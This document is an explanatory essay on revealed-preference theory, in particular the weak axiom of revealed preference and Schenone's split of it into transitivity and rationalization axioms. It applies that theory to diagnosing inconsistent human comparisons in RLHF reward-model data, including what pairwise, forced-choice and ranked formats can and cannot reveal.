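# Diagnosing inconsistent human feedback in preference learning with the split of the weak axiom of revealed preference

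## How human comparisons train a reward model, and what the weak axiom demands of them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text, when it writes fluently but may still give unhelpful or unsafe answers. Few people could write down a rule for what makes an answer good, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which gives answers a numerical score, and then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that preference data is still in use, listing it among the material used for reinforcement learning.

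This assumes that people's choices fit a score. Economists test that assumption with the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which dates to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. It is a condition on choices alone. If a person's choices violate it, no score explains them. The violation can have more than one cause, and the axiom alone isn't enough to tell which.

### From a prompt to a score

To train a reward model, someone supplies a prompt, language models produce two responses, a person chooses between them, and the developer fits a score to many such choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political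 positions can change and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

That record contains only a winner and a loser. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and nobody can tell from the record which of these differences decided the comparison. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives a longer list of what ends up in the single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

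For the last step, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, take off its output layer and put in one that returns a single number. They then need a rule that connects numbers to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(x) for the score of response x to a given prompt. The probability that a person prefers x to y is then

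P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 7 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only score differences. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that direct preference optimisation is based on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

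Economists would recognise r as a utility function, which gives every option a number, higher for x than for y exactly when the person prefers x. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms interchangeably, referring to a "reward (or utility) function". A reward model is therefore an estimate of a utility function. Because its scores are numbers, it always ranks one response above the other or scores them equally. Its rankings are also transitive: if r(x) is at least r(y), and r(y) is at least r(z), then r(x) is at least r(z).

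People's choices can form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which a group of annotators compares three responses. The group prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of two thirds corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08. But the gaps of any score add up to zero around a cycle, because the last step returns to the starting score. No reward model can therefore match these three win rates, however large it is and however much data it gets.

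### Menus, choices and preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person sometimes picks the response with the lower score by chance. The classical theory of choice does not include this randomness, and its definitions are easier to follow without it.

For a fixed prompt with a finite set of candidate responses, a menu is any non-empty subset of those responses, so the usual pair is a menu of two. A choice correspondence c assigns to each menu S the set c(S) of responses the person would choose from it. This set is never empty, and if it contains several responses, they are tied.

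A preference, in the economist's strict sense, is a relation "at least as good as" with the two properties that scores have. It is complete: for any x and y, either x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, or both. It is also transitive: if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A person chooses by maximising a score u if, from every menu, they choose exactly the options whose score no other option on the menu exceeds:

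c(S) = all x in S such that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in S.

That is the kind of annotator that reward modelling takes for granted, give or take some noise.

### The weak axiom

Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, using only what people buy at which prices. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) traces how the axiom he proposed for shoppers with budgets became a general condition on choice. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) gives four ways to read Samuelson's original wording when ties are possible. The most common reading is equivalent to the following.

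Take two menus S and T that both contain x and y. If x is in c(S) and y is in c(T), then x is in c(T).

Suppose a person chooses x from a menu that contains y, and so treats x as at least as good as y. The weak axiom requires that whenever they choose y from any menu that contains x, they also choose x.

Suppose an annotator sees three chatbot answers to the question about South Africa's president. Answer A gives only the name. Answer B adds a paragraph on how the office works. Answer C pads that paragraph out to a full page. When shown A and B, the annotator picks B, which seems more informative. When shown all three, they notice how much of the extra text is padding and pick A. Let S be the menu {A, B, C} and T the menu {A, B}. The annotator chose A from S when B was available, and chose B from T when A was available, so WARP requires A to be among the choices from T. It was not, so the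 annotator's choices violate WARP. No score could have produced these choices, because B would have to score above A to be picked from T and below A for A to be picked from S.

Economists credit the classical theorem on WARP to Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971). If the set of options is finite and every menu is observed, a person's choices satisfy WARP if and only if some complete and transitive preference explains them. A preference explains the choices if, from every menu, the person chooses the options that are best by that preference. Because the set is finite, a utility function explains them too. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as.

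One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a score u explains the choices, and the person chooses x from S when y is available and y from T when x is available. Then u(x) is at least u(y), and u(y) is at least as high as every other score in T. So u(x) is also at least as high as every score in T, which means x is among the choices from T.

The other direction builds the preference out of the choices. The lecture notes *Revealed Preferences and Utility Functions* (2018) do this by cases, using only pairs and a menu of three. We call x at least as good as y if the person chooses x, alone or in a tie, from the pair {x, y}. This relation is complete because the person always chooses something. For transitivity, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. If the person chooses z from the menu {x, y, z}, WARP implies that they also choose y, and if they choose y, WARP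 implies that they also choose x. So x is among the choices in every case. Since the person chooses x when z is available, WARP implies that x is also among the choices from {x, z}, which means x is at least as good as z. Similar steps show that the choices from every larger menu are the best options by this relation.

The theorem concerns only whether choices are consistent, not whether they show good judgment. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1001 and $1001 to $1. That person passes the test, and so would an annotator who always picks the longest answer.

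WARP's guarantee of an ordering also depends on which menus are observed. Observing every menu is more than necessary, since all menus of two and three options are enough. But four responses to one prompt already make six pairs and four menus of three, while a single training example of the kind Dong and colleagues describe covers one pair. If only pairs are observed, the choices satisfy WARP automatically, even if they form a cycle, because WARP compares choices from different menus that share two options, and two different pairs never do. Bossert and Suzumura report that for an arbitrary collection of menus, the condition that guarantees an ordering is a stronger axiom, named after the economist Hendrik Houthakker, which applies to chains of choices linking one option to the next.

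### Which part fails

An annotator's comparisons are choices, and if they are intransitive, no utility function explains them. Intransitivity is therefore one way that choices can fail to fit a utility function, rather than a competing diagnosis.

An exercise in *Revealed Preferences and Utility Functions* shows that an annotator whose pairwise choices form a cycle must violate WARP when they also choose from all three options. Suppose they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If they then pick A from all three, they have chosen A when C was available, so WARP requires A to be among their choices from {A, C}, where they chose only C. Picking B or C violates WARP in the same way, because each option has lost to another in a pair.

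When no utility function explains the choices, it is useful to know whether the problem lies in the ordering of pairs or in the step from pairs to larger menus. A WARP violation alone does not show which, because WARP covers both. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) splits WARP into two conditions, one for each part.

In real data, the same question can get different answers. An annotator may pick A over B on Monday, then B over A on Thursday. A choice correspondence gives one answer per menu, so it is not yet clear what to test. Border describes a similar puzzle in which he eats a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. He may rank the three equally, in which case the lunches reveal a tie. Or he may have made a single choice, of a plan for which dish to eat on which day, in which case this one observation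 reveals almost nothing. An annotator who flips may likewise see no difference between the answers, may have slipped, or may have changed their mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more radical worry that annotators often have no genuine preference to report, and argues that researchers should check for one before they model it. The rate of flipped answers would not settle that question, because it concerns what the labels mean.

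A second fault is that the answers are stable but the pairs do not form an ordering. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. Bossert and Suzumura retell an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a Mr Jones compares properties by counting on how many of three characteristics each one is better. The same habit gives a cycle among chatbot answers. Say an annotator ranks three answers like this:

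| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

An annotator who prefers whichever answer is better on two of three criteria can produce a cycle. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The annotator is following one sensible rule and would make the same choices next week. Ties can also spoil an ordering, even without a cycle. Border cannot tell n micrograms of sugar in his coffee from n + 1, for any n, but he can tell one microgram from ten million. Similarly, annotators may not notice one extra word in an answer, even though they would all notice a thousand.

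In the remaining fault, the pairwise choices form a consistent ordering, but choices from larger menus contradict it. Suppose the annotator who disliked padding also prefers both A and B to C in pairs. Their comparisons then rank B first, A second and C third, with no cycle or ties, so a score can fit all three pairs. The conflict appears only when all three answers are shown together and the annotator picks A instead of B.

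## The theorem that splits the weak axiom in two

The annotator who disliked padding and the annotator who counted criteria both violate WARP once they choose from all three answers, so a WARP test cannot tell them apart. The economist Schenone replaces WARP with two axioms and proves that together they are equivalent to WARP. The first concerns how choices from pairs are ordered, and the second concerns how those choices relate to choices from larger menus.

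He keeps the setting of the classical theorem but infers preferences only from choices between two options. Option x beats y if the person picks only x from {x, y}, and the two tie if the person picks both. Option x is at least as good as y if x beats y or ties with it. An option is unbeaten on a menu if no other option there beats it. Economists say the revealed preference rationalizes, or explains, the choices if c(S) consists of exactly the unbeaten options for every menu S.

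### The transitivity condition

Axiom τ (tau, for transitivity) is a condition on any three options x, y and z:

If c({x, z}) = {x} and z ∈ c({z, y}), then c({x, y}) = {x}.

In words, if x beats z, and z is at least as good as y, then x beats y.

Three patterns break this axiom. In a strict cycle, x beats z, z beats y and y beats x. In a set of intransitive ties, x beats z although y ties with both. In a mixed pattern, x beats z and z beats y, but x only ties with y. Schenone discusses the first two. No other pattern breaks the axiom, because it fails only when x beats z, z is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as x. Each "at least as good" can be a win or a tie, and two of the four combinations are the mixed pattern with the names swapped.

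Schenone's Proposition 1 states that a choice correspondence satisfies Axiom τ if and only if the revealed preference is complete and transitive.

Completeness holds because the person always picks something from a pair. For transitivity, suppose Axiom τ holds, x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. If x were not at least as good as z, then z would beat x. Since x is at least as good as y, z would then also beat y by Axiom τ. This contradicts the assumption that y is at least as good as z.

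For the converse, suppose the revealed preference is complete and transitive, x beats z, and z is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as y. If y were also at least as good as x, then z would be at least as good as x by transitivity, which contradicts x beating z. So x beats y, as the axiom requires.

Neither half of the proof uses a menu of more than two options. We can therefore check whether a person satisfies Axiom τ from all their pairwise choices, including ties, without knowing what they choose from larger menus.

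### The rationalization condition

Axiom ρ (rho, for rationalization) is a condition on any two options x and y and any set of options S:

x ∈ c(S ∪ {x, y}) if and only if x ∈ c({x, y}) and x ∈ c(S ∪ {x}).

The left-to-right direction requires that a person who picks x from a menu also picks x from the pair of x and y, and from the menu without y, for any rival y on the menu. The right-to-left direction requires that a person who picks x from both of these smaller menus also picks x from the full menu.

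Schenone illustrates the axiom with a restaurant story from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered chicken or steak tartare takes the chicken. When frog legs are also on the menu, the same diner takes the steak tartare, because a kitchen that serves frog legs is probably a good one. These choices violate Axiom ρ because the diner picks steak tartare from the menu of three but chicken when only those two are offered.

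The diner has hardly made a mistake. Dean uses the same meal in a set of lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, to raise the question of whether the options are described correctly. Steak tartare from a kitchen of unknown quality is arguably a different dish from steak tartare at a good restaurant. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, similarly suggest that a modest guest who never takes the largest slice of cake is really choosing between combinations of a slice and what is left for the others. Redescribing the options can make such choices consistent with the axiom. But if the description of an option always includes the rest of the menu, no two menus share an option, and no choices could ever violate the axiom.

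Proposition 2 states that a choice correspondence satisfies Axiom ρ if and only if the revealed preference rationalizes it.

Suppose first that the person always picks exactly the unbeaten options. Then x is among the choices from S ∪ {x, y} exactly when neither y nor anything in S beats x. This is the same as x being among the choices from both {x, y} and S ∪ {x}, so the axiom holds.

The other direction takes two steps. Suppose Axiom ρ holds.

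1. Every unbeaten option is among the choices. Let x be unbeaten on the menu {x, p, q, r}. The person picks x, alone or in a tie, from each of the pairs {x, p}, {x, q} and {x, r}. From the pairs with p and q, Axiom ρ puts x among the choices from {x, p, q}. From that menu and the pair with r, it puts x among the choices from {x, p, q, r}. The same step works for each further option, so the argument covers menus of any size.
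2. Every chosen option is unbeaten. Let x be among the choices from a menu T, and let y be any rival on T. Take S in the axiom to be T itself. Adding x and y to T changes nothing, since both are already there, so the axiom puts x among the choices from {x, y}. Therefore y does not beat x.

Transitivity plays no part in this proof. A relation can explain every choice a person makes without being an ordering.

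Theorem 1 combines the propositions to show that Axioms τ and ρ both hold if and only if the revealed preference is complete and transitive and rationalizes every choice. By a classical theorem of Arrow and Sen, WARP holds if and only if some complete and transitive preference rationalizes every choice. That preference must be the revealed one, because a preference that explains choices from all menus also explains choices from pairs. So WARP is equivalent to the two axioms together.

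### An example for each axiom

Schenone gives an example in which only Axiom ρ fails. A shopper chooses among apples, bananas, kiwis and dates. When offered two fruits at a time, the shopper chooses apples over each of the others, treats bananas and kiwis as tied, and chooses either of them over dates. These choices form a consistent ordering, so Axiom τ holds. But when offered all four fruits, the shopper picks apples and dates, which violates Axiom ρ.

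Dates lose to every other fruit in a pair. Axiom ρ fails when x is dates, y is apples and S contains bananas and kiwis, because dates are among the choices from the full menu but not from the pair with apples. Schenone does not list the shopper's choices from menus of three, but they don't matter because the choices from the full menu and that one pair already violate the axiom. Scores of 3 for apples, 2 each for bananas and kiwis, and 1 for dates would fit all six pairs but give the wrong prediction for the full menu.

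In his other example only Axiom τ fails. A traveller chooses among Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Brussels | Amsterdam |
| Brussels, Korea | both |
| Amsterdam, Korea | both |
| all three | Amsterdam and Korea |

Amsterdam beats Brussels, and Brussels ties with Korea, so Axiom τ requires Amsterdam to beat Korea. Axiom τ fails because Amsterdam and Korea tie. Axiom ρ holds because the traveller picks exactly Amsterdam and Korea from the full menu, and these are the only two options that nothing beats. WARP still fails, because Brussels is among the traveller's choices from the pair of Brussels and Korea, and Korea is among the choices from the full menu, which includes Brussels. WARP therefore requires the traveller to pick Brussels from the full menu too.

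No score explains the traveller's choices in the strict sense, since all three places would need equal scores and Amsterdam would also need a higher score than Brussels. But the traveller could still have an underlying score. If they value Amsterdam at 3, Korea at 2 and Brussels at 1, and don't notice differences smaller than 2, they will make every choice in the table. This is the same problem as the sugar in the coffee, and it is much milder than having cyclic preferences. A failure of Axiom τ on its own doesn't mean a person has no underlying score.

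### When two extra options matter only together

In the restaurant, a single extra dish changed the choice. Schenone gives a case that we would miss if we looked for such effects by adding each possible third option to each pair in turn and checking whether anything changes.

There are four options, x, y, z and w. The person picks only x from {x, y}, from {x, y, z} and from {x, y, w}, but their choices from all four options include y. This breaks Axiom ρ, because y loses to x in the pair.

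The choices from the remaining menus can all be consistent. Suppose the person ranks x first, then y, z and w, and follows this ranking on all six pairs and all four menus of three. These ten choices satisfy WARP. But the person chooses y from the menu of all four options, which contradicts choosing x over y in the smaller menus.

Something like this could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose x, z and w are bulleted lists and y is plain prose. An annotator who sees x and y with one other list might still pick x, but switch to y when shown all four, because the lists blur together and the prose stands out. Schenone points to a procedure that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti described in 2012, in which a diner sorts dishes into categories such as Italian and Indian, ignores every category but the best, and only then compares individual dishes. The diner's choice depends on which groups of dishes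 are on offer.

This is consistent with the earlier point that menus of two and three options are enough for the classical theorem. *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (Junnan He, 2012) explains that Sen included all the pairs so that every two options are compared, and all the menus of three to rule out cycles. If WARP holds on a collection of menus that includes all of these, some ordering explains every choice in the collection. This doesn't guarantee that the ordering will explain the choice from an unobserved menu of four.

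Axiom τ is therefore much easier to check than Axiom ρ. With ten options, checking Axiom τ requires only the choices from the 45 pairs. Axiom ρ covers all 1,013 menus of two or more options, and any of the 968 menus with three or more could contain a violation.

### A strict cycle breaks both axioms

The axioms fail independently in the examples of the fruit shopper and the traveller, but not in general. Schenone mentions that every option on a menu may lose to some other option, and that the revealed preference then cannot explain a choice from that menu. He does not spell out that a strict cycle consequently always breaks both of his axioms.

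Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. This cycle violates axiom τ, under which x should beat z because x beats y and y is at least as good as z.

When the person is offered all three options, they must choose at least one, and whatever they pick has lost to another option in a pair, as in the earlier argument that a cycle violates WARP. Axiom ρ rules this out, so ρ fails too.

A longer cycle works the same way. Each option loses to the one before it, so any choice from the menu made up of the whole cycle violates Axiom ρ. Axiom τ also fails, because applying it repeatedly along the cycle would imply that the first option beats the last, but the last beats the first.

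So if Axiom ρ holds and Axiom τ fails, at least one tie must be involved, as with the traveller. If the format does not allow ties, every failure of Axiom τ is a strict cycle, so Axiom ρ also fails, at least when the person chooses from a large enough menu.

The proof depends on the rule that the person must choose something, which some theorists drop. *Choice functions and hard choices* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2021) studies "hard choices", where a person has no good reason to pick any option over the others, and lets the person choose nothing from a menu. One of its examples has the same cycle as above and an empty choice from {x, y, z}. The person now chooses exactly the unbeaten options from every menu, since the full menu has none and the person picks none. Axiom ρ holds and only Axiom τ fails. An annotator with cyclic preferences who may skip a question could therefore break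 only Axiom τ, while one who has to answer would break both axioms.

When both axioms fail, the person may have only a cycle, or both a cycle and a menu effect. A check that is not in Schenone's paper but follows from Proposition 2 can tell these cases apart. The first step is to set aside every menu on which each option loses to another, since Axiom ρ must fail there whatever the person chooses. The second is to compare the person's choices on the remaining menus with the unbeaten options. If they match on every menu, the cycles account for both failures. If they differ on any menu, the person's choices also depend on the menu in a way that the cycles don't force.

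The annotator who counted criteria chose A over B, B over C and C over A. With only these three answers, the only menu larger than a pair is the one containing all three. It is set aside because each answer on it loses to another, so there is no evidence of a menu effect. If a fourth answer, D, beats each of the other three in pairs, then D is the only unbeaten answer on the menu of all four. If the annotator picks a different answer from that menu, the cycle does not explain the choice.

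### How older splits divide the axiom

Economists had taken WARP apart before. The best-known split is Sen's, from 1971, and it uses two conditions that Dean describes as going "from large to small" and "from small to large". For menus S and T, with S contained in T:

- **α (contraction):** if x is in S and x ∈ c(T), then x ∈ c(S).
- **β (expansion):** if x and y are both in c(S), and y ∈ c(T), then x ∈ c(T).

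Under α, an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen when the menu shrinks, if it is still available. Under β, if two options are both chosen from a small menu, then either both or neither are chosen when the menu grows.

Dean leaves it as an exercise to show that α and β together are equivalent to WARP. Suppose WARP holds. To show α, suppose the person picks x from T, and let z be something they pick from the smaller menu S, which contains x. They picked x from T when z was available, so by WARP x is also among the choices from S. To show β, suppose x and y tie on S and the person picks y from T. They picked x from S when y was available, so by WARP x is also among the choices from T. In the other direction, suppose α and β hold, the person picks x from a menu containing y, and they pick y from some menu T containing x. By α, both are among the choices from {x, y}. Since y is among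 the choices from T, β implies that x is too, as WARP requires.

Deriving α from WARP again requires that the person choose something from every menu. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) gives the counterexample of someone who picks x from a menu but nothing from a subset of it that contains x, which violates α but not WARP.

Sen's two conditions resemble Schenone's two axioms in some cases but not in others, as the table shows. The resemblance holds for the fruit shopper, who breaks α, because dates win on the full menu and lose in a pair, but can satisfy β. It also holds for the traveller, who satisfies α but breaks β, because Brussels and Korea tie in a pair but only Korea is chosen from the full menu. The table also includes Sen's condition γ, which requires that an option among the choices from both S and T is also among the choices from the combined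 menu S ∪ T. Here the two menus need not be nested. For the fruit shopper, the table assumes that choices from menus of three follow the pairwise ranking.

| Choices | τ | ρ | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit shopper | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Traveller | fails | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Strict cycle of three, one option picked from the full menu | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |
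| x and y tie and both beat z; only x picked from all three | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails |

A person with a strict cycle satisfies β, since that condition applies only to ties and there are none. The person violates only α, the condition about shrinking menus, even though the pairs are already inconsistent. In the last row, the pairs form an ordering, but β still fails. Sen's split sorts violations by whether the menu grew or shrank, so a failure of α or β does not show whether the pairs form an ordering, which is what someone fitting a score to pairwise comparisons would like to know.

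α and γ together are a closer match. Sen proved that a choice correspondence satisfies both if and only if some binary relation, transitive or not, explains every choice. Brandt and Harrenstein give this theorem and a single condition equivalent to the pair, which Thomas Schwartz published in 1976. Schwartz's condition is that, for any menus S and T that contain x, x is chosen from S ∪ T if and only if it is chosen from both S and T.

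Axiom ρ is Schwartz's condition with one of the two menus restricted to a pair. On Schenone's domain, where the person chooses from every menu, this restriction does not weaken the condition. If α and γ hold, α gives one direction of Axiom ρ and γ gives the other. Conversely, if Axiom ρ holds, then by Proposition 2 the person chooses the unbeaten options from every menu. An option unbeaten on a menu is also unbeaten on any subset of that menu that contains it, which gives α. An option unbeaten on two menus is unbeaten on their union, which gives γ.

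Sen's theorem allows any relation to explain the choices, while Schenone's proposition uses only the revealed preference. This difference doesn't matter, because any relation that explains the choices from pairs must rank each pair the same way the revealed preference does. Schenone proves a version of this himself. He also shows that it doesn't matter whether "at least as good as" is defined from pairs or, as Sen and Marcel Richter did, from every menu where a person picks x with y available.

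Proposition 2 is therefore close to a restatement of Sen's result with one axiom in place of two. Schenone mainly adds Axiom τ, which tests the ordering whether or not it explains the choices. Sen did have a condition for a weaker kind of transitivity, called δ. Under δ, if x and y are both chosen from a menu, neither can be the only choice from a larger one. But δ corresponds to this weaker transitivity only when some relation already explains the choices, and even then it guarantees only that if x beats y and y beats z, x beats z. The traveller satisfies δ, because two places are chosen together from the full menu, but still fails Axiom τ.

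People often judge options against a reference point, which can be another option on the menu, and this produces choices that WARP forbids. To predict such choices, Hassan Nosratabadi of Rutgers University splits WARP into three independent axioms in *Referential revealed preference theory* (2017). He drops only the axioms that these choices contradict, to keep as much of the classical theory's predictive power as possible. The companion paper *WARP Decompositions* (2017) argues that this directional split generalises Sen's, and that a theory of people who choose by reference points cannot be built on Sen's conditions. Schenone's axioms offer a simpler diagnosis of the same people. He argues that when the reference points are other options on the menu, a menu of two has no third option to serve as one, so Axiom τ should hold and only Axiom ρ should fail. Knowing only that Axiom ρ fails, however,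 is not much help in predicting what these people will choose, which is Nosratabadi's aim.

The split is different for shoppers with budgets. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that WARP does not require a transitive preference in that setting, and that transitivity needs a stronger axiom, GARP. Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice*, split GARP into WARP and a separate ban on a type of cycle.

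Weakening WARP is an alternative to splitting it. *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules* (Ehlers and Sprumont, 2008) forbids only outright reversals, where a person selects x and rejects y on one menu but selects y and rejects x on another. Cyclic choices can pass this test. Someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x in pairs passes if they pick all three from the full menu, because they reject nothing there. If they pick only x from the full menu, they fail, because they have selected x and rejected z after doing the reverse in the pair.

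Ehlers and Sprumont show that a person who passes, and who also satisfies some further simple axioms, must be following the top-cycle rule, applied to a relation in which every pair has a winner. The rule selects every option that can reach all the others on the menu through a chain of wins. In an example that van Hees and colleagues take from earlier work, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and each of them beats w. The rule selects x, y and z because each can reach every other option (x reaches z through y, for instance), while w beats nothing.

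Someone who follows this rule breaks both of Schenone's axioms, and so does someone who picks from the cycle at random. Ehlers and Sprumont's condition can distinguish the two if the person is allowed to report ties and has seen a menu that contains the whole cycle.

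## What each format of comparison data can and cannot reveal

Schenone's theorem assumes that we know what a person chooses from every menu, but reward-model datasets contain far less information. An annotator may see one pair per prompt, rank a few responses, or pick the best of several, often with no way to report a tie. Each format makes some violations of WARP impossible to record, so an annotator may appear consistent only because of the format.

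### Pairs

If an annotator compares two responses to each prompt only once, the choices can't violate WARP on any prompt, no matter how many prompts the annotator labels. Axiom τ links three options, and Axiom ρ links a menu to smaller ones, so a single pair can't break either. Scoring the winner 1 and the loser 0 explains each choice.

The developer may still find that no reward model fits the million labels well, since one model has to predict all of them from the text. But a poor fit could come from the model's limits, noise or disagreement between annotators, and the axioms can't distinguish these causes.

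*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts tend to have larger score gaps and so give better data. An option would then be a prompt together with its response, and three options could form a cycle, but random pairing would almost never produce all three comparisons among the same three options. If each option appears in two comparisons on average, the expected number of complete triples is about 2³/6, or 1.3, however large the dataset is.

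To test Axiom τ, an annotator should therefore compare every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers and notes that even three answers per question are not always enough. If a judge picks B over both A and C, neither choice between A and C can create a cycle.

Pairwise comparisons cannot test axiom ρ, however many the annotator makes. If no menu is larger than a pair, the set S in the axiom can contain only x and y. The axiom then requires only that x be among the choices from {x, y} if and only if it is among the choices from {x, y}, which is always true.

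We therefore can't infer anything about larger menus from transitive pairs. The annotator who disliked padding ranked B above A and A above C in pairs. Counting ties, the annotator could answer the menu of all three in seven ways, and only choosing B alone agrees with that ranking. The pairs would be the same in all seven cases. Pairs can therefore never show that Axiom ρ holds, but if they form a strict cycle, the axiom must fail once the annotator has to pick from the whole cycle.

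### Forced choice

If the annotator must pick exactly one response from every menu, there are no ties, so every failure of Axiom τ is a strict cycle. A strict cycle also violates Axiom ρ, so in this format Axiom ρ implies Axiom τ.

Forced choice rules out the case of the traveller, whose pairwise choices were intransitive but still explained every choice, because that case requires ties. The remaining possibilities are that both axioms hold, only Axiom ρ fails, or both fail.

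Removing the tie button doesn't make the traveller consistent, though. The traveller chose Amsterdam over Brussels and tied Korea with both. If they now have to flip a coin for each tie, one of the four possible results is Brussels over Korea and Korea over Amsterdam, which completes a strict cycle. So a person with a valid underlying score will appear to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. Someone who picks at random in all three pairs produces a cycle just as often, even though the traveller, unlike them, reliably prefers Amsterdam to Brussels.

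We can count how much a tie button adds. Under forced choice, the three pairs among three responses can come out in eight ways: six orderings and two strict cycles. With ties there are 27 patterns, and 14 of them break Axiom τ:

- 2 are strict cycles
- 6 are intransitive ties, where x beats y and z ties with both
- 6 are mixed patterns, where x beats z, z beats y, and x ties with y.

Developers who collect ties but discard them before training will miss 12 of these 14, because the remaining wins in those 12 always fit a score.

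### Ties from differences too small to notice

Intransitive ties can come from differences that people don't notice, such as a slight difference in the amount of sugar in two cups of coffee. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) builds a formal theory on this idea.

Luce called the resulting relation a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option has a score u, and there is a fixed threshold δ greater than zero:

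x beats y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If neither option beats the other, they tie. *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (Jamison and Lau, 1973) brought semiorders into the economic theory of choice, where the usual assumptions imply that people can tell options apart almost perfectly.

Someone with a threshold like this must violate Axiom τ but can satisfy Axiom ρ. The highest-scoring option on a menu is never beaten, so every menu has at least one unbeaten option, and the person can always pick exactly the unbeaten ones. Violating τ in this way is fairly harmless for reward modelling, because u still scores the winner of every pair above the loser.

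A threshold can explain only some violations of Axiom τ. If x beats z and z beats y, then u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than 2δ, so x must beat y. A threshold therefore can't produce strict cycles or mixed patterns, but it can produce the six patterns of intransitive ties.

An annotator may also tie a warm answer with an accurate one because they don't know how to weigh warmth against accuracy. If someone corrects a typo in the warm answer, the annotator will prefer the corrected version to the original, but may still tie both versions with the accurate answer. An annotator with a threshold could make the same choices among these three answers.

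A fourth answer can separate the two explanations. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, gives a theorem of Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, which states that a relation on a finite set comes from a score and a threshold if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Nothing beats itself.
2. If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
3. If w beats x and x beats y, then for any z, w beats z or z beats y.

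For the second condition, the gaps u(w) − u(x) and u(y) − u(z) add up to more than 2δ. Their sum also equals (u(w) − u(z)) + (u(y) − u(x)), so at least one of these two differences must be more than δ.

Suppose someone also corrects a typo in the accurate answer. The annotator prefers each corrected version to its original, but judges each warm answer tied with each accurate one. This violates the second condition, so no single score with a threshold can explain these judgments. The annotator's difficulty is in comparing warmth with accuracy.

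### Several responses per prompt

Some datasets have several responses per prompt but can't reveal a cycle, because each annotator ranked the responses in order. To train InstructGPT, a 2022 model, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yielded every possible pair, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine (Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

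Pairs taken from a ranking are always transitive, whatever the annotator would have said about each pair separately, so the absence of cycles in such data is not evidence about the annotators. If an annotator compared four responses in six separate pairs without ties, there would be 64 possible patterns, and only 24 of them would correspond to rankings. With nine responses, there would be about 69 billion patterns and 362,880 rankings. Ties within a ranking are also transitive, because two responses that share a place with a third also share a place with each other.

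The pairs from one ranking aren't independent evidence. Lambert reports that the reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses, so each prompt counted as one update.

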